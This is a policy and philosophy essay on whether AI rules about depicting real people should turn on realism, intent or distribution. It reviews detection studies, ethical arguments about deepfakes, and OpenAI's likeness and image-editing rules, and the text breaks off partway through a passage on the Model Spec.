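# Should AI content policies about real people turn on realism, intent or distribution?

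## Three ways to draw the line, and six example requests

Generative AI systems can produce pictures, video, audio and text in which a real person does or says something that never happened. The user types a description, or uploads a photograph or a short recording of speech. In pictures, video and audio, the person is identified by their likeness, which means the features by which others recognise them, including face, body and voice. In text, a name is usually enough to identify them.

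AI developers decide what their models will produce, platforms decide what users may post, and lawmakers decide what to punish and what platforms must take down. They worry about much the same harms but draw the line in different places. A rule based on realism forbids a fake photograph but allows a cartoon of the same scene. A rule based on intent allows both unless the user means to deceive someone, and a rule based on distribution applies only once somebody posts the file.

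### The tests

A realism test depends on whether viewers could mistake the depiction for a real recording of the person. An intent test depends on why someone makes or shares it, such as to deceive, harass or mock. A distribution test depends on whether someone publishes it, where, and to whom.

The choice of test also determines who can apply it, though the people choosing often don't notice this. Realism is mostly a property of the file. Intent is in a person's mind, and it can change when the file is shared, as when one person makes a picture as a joke and a stranger reposts it as news. Distribution hasn't happened yet when a model receives a request.

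Each test also has an unresolved problem. Realism depends on the viewer, since someone glancing at a phone accepts pictures that a suspicious viewer with a large screen would not. It is also hard to apply to text, where the nearest equivalent is whether readers would think the person really said an invented quotation. An intent test is only as good as the evidence of intent, and anyone can type "this is satire". A distribution test needs a definition of publishing, and it isn't obvious whether a group chat of thirty classmates counts.

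Two further questions apply to most of the rules, whichever of the three tests they start from. One is whether the person depicted consented. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes with the Grok model, as Wu, Li and colleagues recount in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of image generators and their misuse. Under a consent test, it makes no difference whether anyone took the pictures for real photographs. Consent also covers only the uses a person agreed to, so an actor who licenses their voice for one film has not agreed to its use in a campaign advert.

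It also matters who the person is. A public figure is someone whose office, fame or part in public affairs exposes them to more comment than a private person, and rule-makers usually allow more mockery of a prime minister than of a neighbour. The dead can neither agree nor object, though heirs may claim to do so for them. Far less is allowed with minors, and sexual images of them are never allowed, even if the child agrees. A model can often identify a head of government from a name, but it has much more trouble determining whether "a girl in my class" is fifteen or twenty-five.

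### Deepfake, caricature, satire and parody

"Deepfake" and "caricature" describe how a depiction looks or sounds, while "satire" and "parody" describe what its maker is doing with it. The four terms therefore don't lie on a single scale from harmful to harmless, though people often use them as if they did.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video of a real person that looks or sounds authentic. It need not involve a lie or a sexual subject. For example, a film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger, with the actor's consent, has made a deepfake. A caricature exaggerates a person's features so openly that nobody takes it for a recording. Satire is mockery or imitation that comments on a person or on public life. Parody is narrower. It copies a recognisable original, such as a politician's way of speaking or the look of a campaign advert, and its humour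 comes from the difference between the copy and the original. Parody needs some resemblance to work, so it is always in tension with any realism test.

Satire can be photorealistic. Widely shared fakes from the early years of image generators include images of Donald Trump under arrest, Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and, as *What you see is not what you get anymore* notes, Vladimir Putin behind prison bars. A user could have posted any of these images, unchanged, as a joke or as news.

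A pencil sketch of a named colleague performing a sex act won't convince anyone that it happened, but it can still degrade the colleague, who has to work with people who have seen it. A rule based on realism alone gives no grounds for objecting to that sketch, and a rule that allows anything called "satire" gives none for objecting to the arrest photographs.

### How convincing generated images are now

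Ordinary viewers can no longer reliably tell the output of the best generators from photographs. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognise AI images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found similar results in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a controlled experiment using the kinds of pictures people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Each of the 136 participants judged twenty images, half of them real. They recognised 48.5% of the fakes from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max, about what guessing would give, but 93% of those from the weakest generator. They also mistook 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes.

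Studies disagree on whether people can spot AI-generated faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people sorted real portraits from ones that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025, and their average score was 85.2%. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), untrained viewers judged one picture at a time. They were right 75% to 82% of the time with faces from GPT-5's image generator but only about 57% of the time with faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, so newer generators' faces are not always harder to spot. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores. Its 110 viewers identified about 20% of the invented faces that ChatGPT had made as fake, and scored 43% overall, which is worse than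 guessing.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers prepared the pictures. Guo and colleagues used the generators' output unedited, and most of the GPT-5 faces they examined looked too perfect, which untrained viewers can easily spot. Kramer and colleagues adjusted each synthetic face's brightness, contrast, saturation and blur until it resembled an everyday snapshot. If that is the explanation, someone who puts a little effort into deceiving people can expect results closer to the 20% than to the 85%.

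None of those faces belonged to a real person, whereas content rules about real people concern faces that viewers may already know. Those faces are harder to generate because the image has to pass both as a photograph and as that person. Kramer and colleagues then tested this with 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and the paper's title states their conclusion.

The participants in these experiments also knew there were fakes to find. People scrolling through a feed usually get no such warning, and a warning seems to matter. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which seventeen radiologists read a mix of real and synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% of them identified the ChatGPT-made images as AI output; once they knew, they sorted 75% of the images correctly. In October, Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* that 43% of US voters said AI adverts had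 fooled them during the year's campaign. That figure is self-reported and excludes people who still don't realise they were fooled.

When image generators were poor, a realism test caught only the skilful fakes. Now almost any request for a photographic picture can produce one that many viewers will believe, so the test mostly separates photographic styles from drawn ones, and the user chooses the style.

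Realism also doesn't account for all of the damage. Wu and colleagues point out that even a visibly flawed image can lead to a serious mistake when the recipient trusts the sender or the site that shows it. They also cite a 2026 case in which Chinese authorities detained a person who had posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The post was labeled as AI-generated, but a viewer can accept that AI made the video and still believe that the bridge collapsed.

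### Four points at which a rule can act

Somebody can stop, label or take down a depiction at four points, and different people know the relevant facts at each.

| Point | Who can act | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer, through the model and its filters | The prompt, any uploaded files, the conversation, the account | The result, the real purpose, the destination, proof of consent |
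| Finished output | The developer, through an output check | All of the above, plus the image, video or text itself | The real purpose, the destination, proof of consent |
| Publication | The person who posts, and the platform | The caption, the posting account, the intended audience, perhaps a provenance signal | The prompt, the source photograph, the conversation |
| Later spread | Platforms, journalists, courts, the person depicted | The actual reach, viewers' reactions, complaints | Often the original caption, the label and the maker's identity |

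Request time is when the model or its filters must decide, using only the information in the first row of the table. An output check is a filter that inspects the finished image, video or text before the user sees it. This is the earliest point at which anyone can judge realism by looking. A provenance signal is metadata or a watermark that shows AI made a file and identifies the tool.

The boundary between request and output is less clear than the table suggests, because users now edit in conversation. Someone can start with a harmless portrait and change it a little at each turn, so that no single instruction looks alarming. Wu and colleagues therefore want developers to test whole sequences of edits rather than single prompts. Also, when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it outside the developer's account controls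 and moderation. For those models, effective controls begin only when someone publishes the output.

Images also lose information as they spread. A screenshot or a platform's routine re-encoding can strip a file's metadata, and a repost can drop the caption that made the joke clear. Sometimes a watermark survives, and in July 2026 Google's watermark detector helped to debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalised US senator. That works only for generators that add the watermark, and even then the watermark is evidence of where the picture came from and does not settle whether the scene took place.

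The table shows a problem with the tests, which depend on information that becomes available at different stages. Realism can be judged once the output is finished. At the time of the request, the only evidence of intent is the user's own account, and intent becomes easier to judge once there is a caption and a posting history. Distribution can only be predicted until the picture is published. The person depicted is the only one who knows for certain whether they consented, and they are typically the last to hear of the picture.

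### Six requests

Six invented requests, A to F, show where the tests come apart.

- A: An ink caricature of a serving head of government as a baby. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, so it passes a realism test easily, but its purpose is to belittle and its subject has not consented.
- B: A photorealistic picture of the same politician in handcuffs, which the user calls satire. The realism test and the user's stated intent point in opposite directions, and later viewers may see the picture without the word "satire" anywhere near it.
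- C: A classmate's holiday photo, edited to put her in a bikini, "just for me". If the user is telling the truth there is no distribution at all and nobody to deceive, while the consent test, and possibly her age, point the other way.
- D: A video of a dead civil-rights leader telling jokes. The intent may be affectionate and the result may look entirely real, and the only people left to ask for consent are the heirs.
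- E: A campaign parody in a candidate's cloned voice, with a small AI label. The voice is realistic because the parody depends on it, the purpose is political comment, and the intended audience is the electorate, some of whom will miss the label.
- F: A written monologue of invented quotations by a named senator. There is no face or voice for a realism test to work on, and whether readers take the words for real depends heavily on where someone pastes them and under what heading.

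## What makes a false depiction wrong: the arguments

People who disagree about the six requests often disagree first about whom a fake harms. If it mainly harms viewers, by giving them false beliefs, the ink caricature (A) is harmless and the photorealistic arrest (B) is serious. If it mainly harms the person shown, the classmate's edited holiday photo (C) looks worse than either, even if the user never shows it to anyone. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued for both positions since about 2019, and the two lead to different tests.

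### Trust in recordings

Nobody has time to check everything they hear, so people need some sources they can trust without much verifying, and video became one of them. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes it in *Seeing is not believing* as often the next best thing to being there. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trusted video partly because it was slow and expensive to fake, whereas anyone could draw a sketch or tell a lie.

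In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis makes the argument more exact with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and a 50% chance that a video would surface if it happened. If only 1% of innocent ministers would face a fake video of a bribe, seeing one raises the probability of guilt from 10% to about 85%. If cheap generators push that 1% up to 20%, the same video raises it only to about 22%. Skyrms measures information by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, so the video's information drops from about 3.1 bits to 1.1. A genuine video loses as much information as a fake, because viewers can't tell them apart.

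Fallis's argument supports a realism test for depictions that reach an audience, or might reach one, but gives little reason to restrict private ones. A cartoon of the bribe doesn't change the numbers, because nobody treats a cartoon as footage. Nor does a perfectly convincing fake that stays on its maker's laptop.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is concerned more with what keeps ordinary speakers honest than with false beliefs. Recordings sometimes correct a lie after the fact, as when the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon in 1974. More often they discourage lies in advance, because people describe public events carefully when somebody may have filmed them. This deterrent weakens once anyone can plausibly call a recording fake. A video then becomes another piece of testimony, only as credible as its maker's reputation. Catherine Kerner and Mathias Risse also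 describe video as a backstop for disputed testimony, in a passage quoted in Daily Philosophy's *Deepfakes, deception, and distrust*. Their own paper, *Beyond Porn and Discreditation*, is more tentative than Rini's. They frame the issue in terms of people's rights as knowers and count creative uses among the technology's promises.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named a related problem, the "liar's dividend", in *Deep Fakes* (2019). When the public knows about fakes, liars benefit because they can dismiss genuine evidence against them. Doubt can also do damage when nobody is lying. Rini describes how opponents of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, called a 2018 video of him machine-made. It probably wasn't, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

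The liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss a real recording as fake, gives content policies little reason to refuse a particular request. A politician caught on tape can make this claim as long as the public knows that convincing fakes exist, and one more picture of someone in handcuffs adds almost nothing to that knowledge. An openly labelled deepfake may add as much to it as a deceptive one. The dividend is a good reason to build provenance signals, which help people vouch for real recordings.

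Other philosophers think the threat is overstated. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that social norms are much of what makes recordings trustworthy, and that the long history of doctored photographs offers precedents for deepfakes. In *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves* (2022), Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply directly to Fallis and defend photographs and videos as evidence. Rini had anticipated the comparison with doctored photographs, answering that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that a faker whose first video is doubted can have software make a second one to corroborate it.

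This dispute is partly empirical, and some evidence now favours the pessimists. Tan and colleagues' participants readily mistook real photographs for fakes, which is the kind of loss Fallis predicted, though they were looking for fakes. But Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that technical quality does not determine whether people believe a fake. If so, a realism test that examines only the pixels will misjudge some of the fakes that deceive people.

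An argument based on false beliefs will also miss fakes that deceive nobody. Rini quotes a 2018 Reddit request for a gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, which the poster hoped to spread through large WhatsApp channels. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done", the poster wrote. Nobody seems to have made the video, but the plan might have worked, and the argument has trouble accounting for what would have been wrong with it.

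### The complaint of the person shown

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that neither defamation nor invasion of privacy fully captures the wrong in sexual deepfakes. A defamatory picture must make its subject look depraved or ridiculous, which a fake sexual image of a child does not do. Invasion of privacy requires an intrusion into someone's real affairs, and there is none if the maker started from an ordinary public photograph, however much the result feels like one.

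Several philosophers have therefore looked for a right over one's own likeness. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) argues that people have a fundamental moral right to protection against the manipulation of "hyper-realistic" digital versions of them, because a person's identity is closely tied to their face and voice. On this view, the manipulation is wrong mainly because the person has not consented to it. But the right is still limited by realism, so it presumably would not cover the pencil sketch of a colleague.

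Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins dropped that limit in 2023. According to Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at face value* (2026), they argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in managing their own relations with other people. Someone who distributes a deliberately false depiction without consent violates that right, even if viewers don't believe the depiction. For example, a woman's colleagues can know that a sexual video of her is fake and still find it hard to treat her as they did before. The argument still requires that someone see the depiction, so it combines a consent test with a distribution test.

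Benn moves the wrong back to the moment of making. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Consent to sex is not consent to a picture of it. A couple filmed by a hidden camera in a rented flat has a complaint about the filming, whatever they agreed to do with each other.
2. The couple has that complaint because the picture is *of* them. It looks like them, and it came from light that their bodies reflected into a camera.
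3. Both links can survive editing. A filter that makes a sexual photograph look like a cartoon does not remove the need for consent.
4. Someone who turns an innocent photograph into pornography creates a need for consent that the original photograph did not have.

So anyone who makes a pornographic deepfake without consent wrongs the person in it, even if they never share it and nobody would believe it. Benn allows that the link between a person and an image can become too weak to support a claim. If an editor takes a single pixel from a photograph of someone to set a skin tone, that person probably has no claim.

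For C, much depends on what counts as pornography, and a bikini alone doesn't make a picture pornographic. Benn borrows a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea, which depends on whether most of the intended audience can reasonably be expected to use the material as pornography. Under that definition, the user's assurance that the picture is "just for me" counts more against the request than for it. The definition also makes Benn's consent test depend in part on purpose, so the test isn't fully independent of an intent test.

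Kirkpatrick's argument covers more than sexual images. Suppose someone owes you £50 and means to pay, but you steal their chequebook and forge a cheque for exactly £50. You have taken only what you were owed, but you have still wronged them, because only they had the standing to sign. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake is similar, because its maker uses a person's face or voice to produce a performance that only that person could authorise. On this view, labelling a deepfake doesn't make it acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery acceptable.

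Such a broad claim could forbid many harmless things, such as taking a stranger's photo to the hairdresser, painting a celebrity in oils, or drawing a crude cartoon of a politician for a television show. Kirkpatrick tries to exempt these by distinguishing *depicting* someone from *simulating* them. A painter or cartoonist depicts a person by using their own skill to interpret what they see, while deepfake software simulates the person by using their biometric data as raw material.

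That distinction works for human artists but much less well for image generators. In A, the user types a sentence and a model draws the caricature, quite possibly using what it learned from photographs of the politician. Taken literally, Kirkpatrick's distinction could permit a cartoonist's drawing and condemn an identical one from a model. The politician seems to have no complaint about the second drawing that wouldn't also apply to the first. The distinction also fits F poorly, because invented quotations use no face or voice, yet the senator may care as much about false words as about a false video.

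### The pervert's dilemma

The disagreement over private images goes back to a puzzle that Carl Öhman published in 2020 under the name "the pervert's dilemma". A person, B, takes pictures that A has posted online and uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of A. Öhman then stipulates that A can never find out and that B can never show the file to anyone else. Three claims about this case each seem plausible:

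1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. If the person can never find out and nobody else can ever see the file, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

These claims can't all be true, because if the third holds, the deepfake and the fantasy are either both innocent or both wrong.

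Öhman's solution uses "levels of abstraction", an idea he took from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), an essay on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains it with the example of hate speech. The target of a slur may shrug it off, and an observer who considers only the two people involved will then find no injury, but slurs as a practice can still harm an ethnic group. In the same way, Öhman thinks, nothing distinguishes the unshareable deepfake from a fantasy if we look only at A and B. He sees a difference when we look at deepfake pornography as a social practice, because it helps reduce women to sexual objects and sexual fantasy in general does not. This fits a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, cited by Benn, in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those used women's faces.

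There are good objections to this answer. Kirkpatrick asks us to imagine that the victim is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. Kirkpatrick suspects that most people would still think B had wronged him, and gender oppression can't be the whole reason. Öhman thought that a man who draws crude sexual pictures of women he has met probably does nothing wrong, because such drawing is not a common tool of oppression. Danaher doubts this distinction between drawings and deepfakes, since the same attitudes could lie behind both. Öhman's argument also depends on the social effects of deepfakes, which depend on people sharing them and using them as weapons. Those effects are an odd basis for objecting to a file that can't be shared.

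The other replies differ over which claim to give up. Story and Jenkins give up the first, at least in its general form, because they find it "not obvious" that someone who makes such a file and keeps it private does anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick rejects the third, arguing that even a secret deepfake, unlike a fantasy in someone's head, is a lasting object made from another person's face. Benn's argument also leads to rejecting the third claim. Danaher mostly declines to choose. He points out that real files can leak, and he isn't sure what he would think of one that couldn't.

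For rules about AI services, Danaher's reply seems the most useful. Öhman's two conditions never hold when someone asks a company's model for a picture. The user can save the result and send it to the whole class, and the company can't rule that out. The company also takes part by receiving the photograph and making the image, whereas a fantasy involves no second party. A developer can therefore refuse C without having solved the dilemma, because nobody can check a user's promise to keep the image private.

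The dilemma matters more when people run models on their own computers, because the image might then stay private. It also matters to lawmakers deciding whether to punish making as well as sharing. Story and Jenkins think sharing is what clearly creates the wrong. Kirkpatrick thinks B has already committed a wrong before sharing, and that sharing adds secondary wrongs, which may still be very serious.

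### What the maker meant

The arguments so far do not make intent central, although most people consider it when they assign blame. Someone who fakes a candidate's voice to send voters to the wrong polling station deserves more blame than someone who makes the same clip for a class on misinformation. Kirkpatrick uses a similar teaching example to argue that if a stranger later cuts out the explanation and spreads the clip, the fault lies in that distribution and not in the original making. An intent test allows different verdicts on the original maker and the stranger, while a realism test gives the same verdict on both because the clip looks the same.

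An intent test also protects mockery in a way the other tests do not. A satirist and a fraudster may both want a good likeness, but only the satirist wants the audience to know it is fake.

But intent is better evidence of how much to blame the maker than of whether anyone got hurt. In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party later said it had only wanted to start a conversation, but Rini notes that some commenters took the video as real. If the party was telling the truth, it deceived people without intending to. The classmate in C may also feel as degraded by an admirer's edit as by a bully's.

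Intent is also easy to deny. When Facebook announced a ban on deepfakes in early 2020 with an exemption for parody and satire, Rini predicted that bad actors would exploit the ambiguity. And people often have more than one purpose. The person who requested the Kadyrov video was protesting against the reported execution of more than 200 gay people, but the video was meant to humiliate Kadyrov by portraying him as gay. That request would be hard to classify as either political comment or harassment.

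### Room for ridicule

The case for protecting satire starts from the concern that politicians could veto most jokes about themselves if everyone had full authority over their own likeness. People have to live with the decisions of those in power, so they need ways to criticise the powerful that reach a wide public. Ridicule is in some ways better suited to this than a reasoned essay, because it takes a few seconds to understand and attacks the dignity that officials often use to deflect criticism. Its targets rarely consent, and they are poor judges of when it has gone too far. So a rule that allowed mockery only if the target agreed or the mockery was kind would mostly suppress mockery that is effective as criticism.

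This is a convincing argument against applying a consent test to A. It also applies to many cruel depictions, because a cartoonist who draws a head of government as a screaming baby means the picture to sting.

Realism makes the argument harder. Some parodies, like the one in E, would lose their point without it. One of the best-known early deepfakes has Barack Obama insulting Trump, with the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice, and it would have been much duller as a drawing. But satirists managed for centuries with pens and impressions, and someone who can't have a photorealistic picture of an arrest can still have a cartoon of it. If the joke still works once viewers know the picture is fake, a label does the satirist little harm, but if it works only on people who believe it, it is functioning as a hoax. This favours requiring a clear label over refusing the request, at least while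 the label stays attached. The best argument for refusing is that reposting often removes the label.

Kirkpatrick's account protects a cartoonist but not a satirist who uses a cloned voice, even if the satire is labelled. Benn likewise thinks that politicians have reason to object when someone uses their image for a fake speech. But neither argument shows that the politician's claim outweighs the public's interest in the joke. A classmate holds no public power, so the case for ridicule gives almost no support to C. It also gives little support to a sexual deepfake of a politician, unless the sexual content comments on something the politician has done. A drawing of a leader as the naked emperor is easier to defend, and Rea's definition helps to explain why, since hardly anyone would use the drawing as pornography.

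### What argument leaves open

No single test is enough. Fakes that nobody believes can still wrong people, and people do a lot of damage without malice, so neither realism nor intent can be the only test. Some positions also have worse consequences than their holders expect. For example, a right against simulation could rule out AI-drawn cartoons of real people.

Philosophers have not settled whether a truly private deepfake wrongs anyone. Kirkpatrick believes it does but concedes "a genuine intuition stalemate" with those who see only a technological extension of fantasy, and offers the theory mainly to readers who already share the intuition that it is wrong. Several of these arguments also rely on facts that philosophy cannot settle, such as whether people are losing trust in real recordings, whether viewers notice labels, or how much a fake hurts someone when everyone knows it is fake.

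Showing that a depiction is wrong does not by itself justify a rule against it. Danaher says we may think violent fantasies morally bad without wanting the law to police them. A developer that declines C only denies the user a picture, whereas a state that punishes people for making it privately may have to search their phones to prove the offence, and should have a stronger argument for doing so. But refusals by developers are not always the smaller intrusion. If the few companies with the best generators all refuse the same joke about a president, satirists may lose more than they would from an occasional prosecution.

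## What AI developers' own rules say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules about real people. Most of OpenAI's rules concern pictures and voices, and depend on both realism and consent. Anthropic's main rule concerns writing and depends on who the person is. Google, xAI, Midjourney and Meta write their own rules, so agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't amount to an industry standard.

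The rules also differ in whether they apply to the user or the model. Usage policies and service terms bind the user, who accepts them to use the product, while other documents describe how the model should respond. A user can therefore break OpenAI's usage policies with a picture that the model had no reason to refuse under its own instructions.

### OpenAI's likeness clause

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using another person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI gives photorealistic images and voices as examples. The clause is at least a year old, since it also appears in a November 2025 copy of the policies. The latest revision dealt mainly with model training, children and high-stakes uses, and did not change the rule on likeness.

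A user breaks this rule only if the likeness is of a real person who hasn't consented and people could be unsure whether the result is genuine. The rule therefore allows a completely convincing fake of an actor who consents. It also allows an ink caricature drawn without consent, because nobody will wonder whether it is a recording.

The word "could" sets a low threshold. The rule doesn't require that the user intend to deceive anyone or that anyone be fooled, so a satirist who posts a photorealistic fake arrest photo breaks it as much as a hoaxer does. But the clause is about *ways of using* a likeness, so it may allow images that are clearly labeled. A fake arrest photo with "PARODY" printed across the middle arguably confuses nobody. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a label is enough, or whether it must stay visible when the image is screenshotted and reposted, and the verdict on B depends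 on the answer.

OpenAI's clause mentions photorealism only as an example, so images in other styles can break it too. Courtroom artists still draw defendants where cameras are banned, and a fake courtroom sketch of a politician on trial could mislead people without looking like a photograph. For such cases, OpenAI's wording is better than a test based only on how the image looks.

Several other clauses in the same policies don't depend on realism at all:

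- OpenAI bans "non-consensual intimate content" without limiting it to photographs. That plausibly covers the pencil sketch of a colleague.
- It bans sexualising anyone under 18, and consent makes no difference.
- It bans harassment, defamation, fraud and impersonation, which mostly depend on what the user is trying to do or on what the content claims.
- It bans political campaigning and election interference.

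Under the campaigning ban, the parody in a candidate's cloned voice (E) breaks the policy if a campaign makes it, however clearly the campaign labels it. If a comedian makes the same clip for a podcast, the likeness clause applies instead, and the label may matter a good deal. Similarly, the caricature in A is acceptable as a joke between friends, but the same drawing breaks the policy on a campaign leaflet.

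Unlike Facebook's 2020 deepfake ban, these policies contain no exception for satire or parody. Abusers therefore can't exploit one, but satirists depend on how broadly the company interprets words like "harassment".

### Photographs that users upload

OpenAI's rule on editing is much stricter. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) bars users from editing an image or video of any real person without that person's explicit consent, with no exception for public figures, cartoon styles or private use.

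Under this rule, the user in C may not edit the classmate's photo, because she hasn't agreed. That avoids the philosophers' questions about whether a bikini makes a picture pornographic and whether "just for me" is true. Taken literally, the rule also forbids adding a party hat to a friend's photo without asking, or cropping a stranger out of a beach snapshot. Probably few users obey it, and OpenAI probably doesn't expect them to.

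OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar rule. Users may not use the models' image and video inputs to "reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent and all necessary rights". Business customers can use a tool called Prompt-to-Voice to create a synthetic voice from a written description, but they may not use it to copy a real person's voice without express consent. They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Disclosure can't replace consent, which is close to Kirkpatrick's view that admitting to a forgery doesn't excuse it. The likeness clause is more lenient, because it allows uses without consent if they confuse nobody.

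Oddly, the same drawing can be allowed or forbidden depending on how the user asks for it. A user can type the politician's name and ask for an ink caricature of them as a baby without breaching the likeness clause, but needs the politician's explicit consent to upload a press photograph and ask for the same caricature.

OpenAI may have a sensible reason for this. A typed name works only when the model has learned what the person looks like, which usually means the person is famous. An uploaded photo can show anyone, including a classmate. Whether the user types a name or uploads a photo is therefore a rough proxy for whether the person is a public figure, and a model can check it easily. The proxy fails for press photographs of politicians, who get the same protection as the classmate. Benn's argument about photographs gives a more principled reason for the distinction, since a caricature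 generated from a typed name has a looser connection to the person than an edited photo does.

The image policy is partly out of date. It includes rules for the feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, but *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Those feed rules were a kind of distribution test. For example, OpenAI removed realistic graphic violence and sexual acts from the feed to keep it suitable for a broad audience. A distribution rule for audio is still in force. Under the service terms, users may not distribute ChatGPT's spoken replies as standalone recordings. The November 2026 terms also contain a version of the consent rule for photographs, so that rule doesn't depend on the old page.

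The image policy also has an intent test. Users may not create images as a means to "impersonate, harass, intimidate, or otherwise harm the depicted individual". The phrase "otherwise harm" is a problem for A, because if lost dignity or lost votes count as harm, OpenAI has banned most effective political cartoons. OpenAI probably doesn't mean that, given how its staff have explained the policy on public figures.

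### From blanket refusals to an opt-out list

OpenAI changed that policy in March 2025, when it launched a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* quotes the new policy from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the launch. OpenAI would no longer block pictures of adult public figures, but would apply the safeguards it already used when people edited photorealistic uploads. Willison calls this much more permissive than the policy for DALL-E, the company's earlier generator. Public figures who don't want the model to depict them can opt out by filling in a form. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, this option replaced blanket restrictions.

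Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the decision that week. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, gives roughly these reasons:

1. A ban on public figures requires somebody to decide who is important enough to be one. Jang didn't want OpenAI's staff to make that decision, and wanted the same policy to apply to everyone regardless of status. With an opt-out list, people decide for themselves.
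2. Broad refusals feel safe because their costs are hard to see. Nobody hears about the jokes and ideas that never came into being.
3. Small pleasures shouldn't have to justify themselves against worst cases. Jang describes colleagues asking whether the world needs better memes when people could use the same memes to hurt someone, and thinks that this framing undervalues humour.
4. OpenAI had more precise technical tools than before, so it could aim at real-world harm and leave more of the surrounding area open.

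Minors were an exception, and there Jang's team chose the more protective option whenever it had to decide.

The second and third reasons are good arguments against refusing everything, but they would support many different policies. The first leads specifically to an opt-out list, but such a list treats silence as consent. That may be fair to a film star with a publicist, but it is less fair to someone who became briefly famous five years ago and doesn't know that a model can draw them. A reader commenting on Jang's post rightly asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, although a model usually can't draw a private person from a name alone.

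The list also gives powerful people a near-veto over jokes about them. The form covers any depiction of a person, whether a fake photograph or a cartoon. If the head of government in A signed up, users could no longer get even an ink caricature that deceives nobody. Jang wanted to keep OpenAI's employees from acting as arbiters, but under this arrangement the target of the joke decides. How much this matters in practice depends on which politicians have signed up. Limiting the opt-out to realistic depictions would answer most of the objection and still protect people from convincing fakes.

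OpenAI has since moved further towards letting people control how they are depicted. In October 2025, after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). That principle doesn't depend on realism either, and it would also let heirs block depictions.

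The list doesn't distinguish fine art from photorealistic images, but some users want that distinction. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art of public figures differently, arguing that a painting is much less likely to deceive than a photorealistic image. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied, promising to log the idea as a feature request. One post is weak evidence of how the filters behave, but it suggests that at least one artist found they didn't take style into account.

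### What OpenAI tells its models about intent

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the *Model Spec*, a public document that it also uses in training. Three passages in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bear on real people, although OpenAI wrote them for requests of every kind. The company has revised the document at least twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 revision covered teenagers' relationships with assistants, false premises and the model's limits, and included some small changes that OpenAI doesn't itemise. The three passages have probably survived these revisions.

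Under OpenAI's rules, the model should assume good intentions when some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable and others aren't. OpenAI's example is a user who types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own shares rather than refuse. Similarly, a user who asks for a cartoon of a prime minister in handcuffs should get the benefit of the doubt. The model should refuse only under a specific rule, not because it has a bad feeling about the user.

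OpenAI also tells the model to "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. If a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, even though the formula is in school textbooks. If a user simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it without asking whether the user intends to build the bomb.

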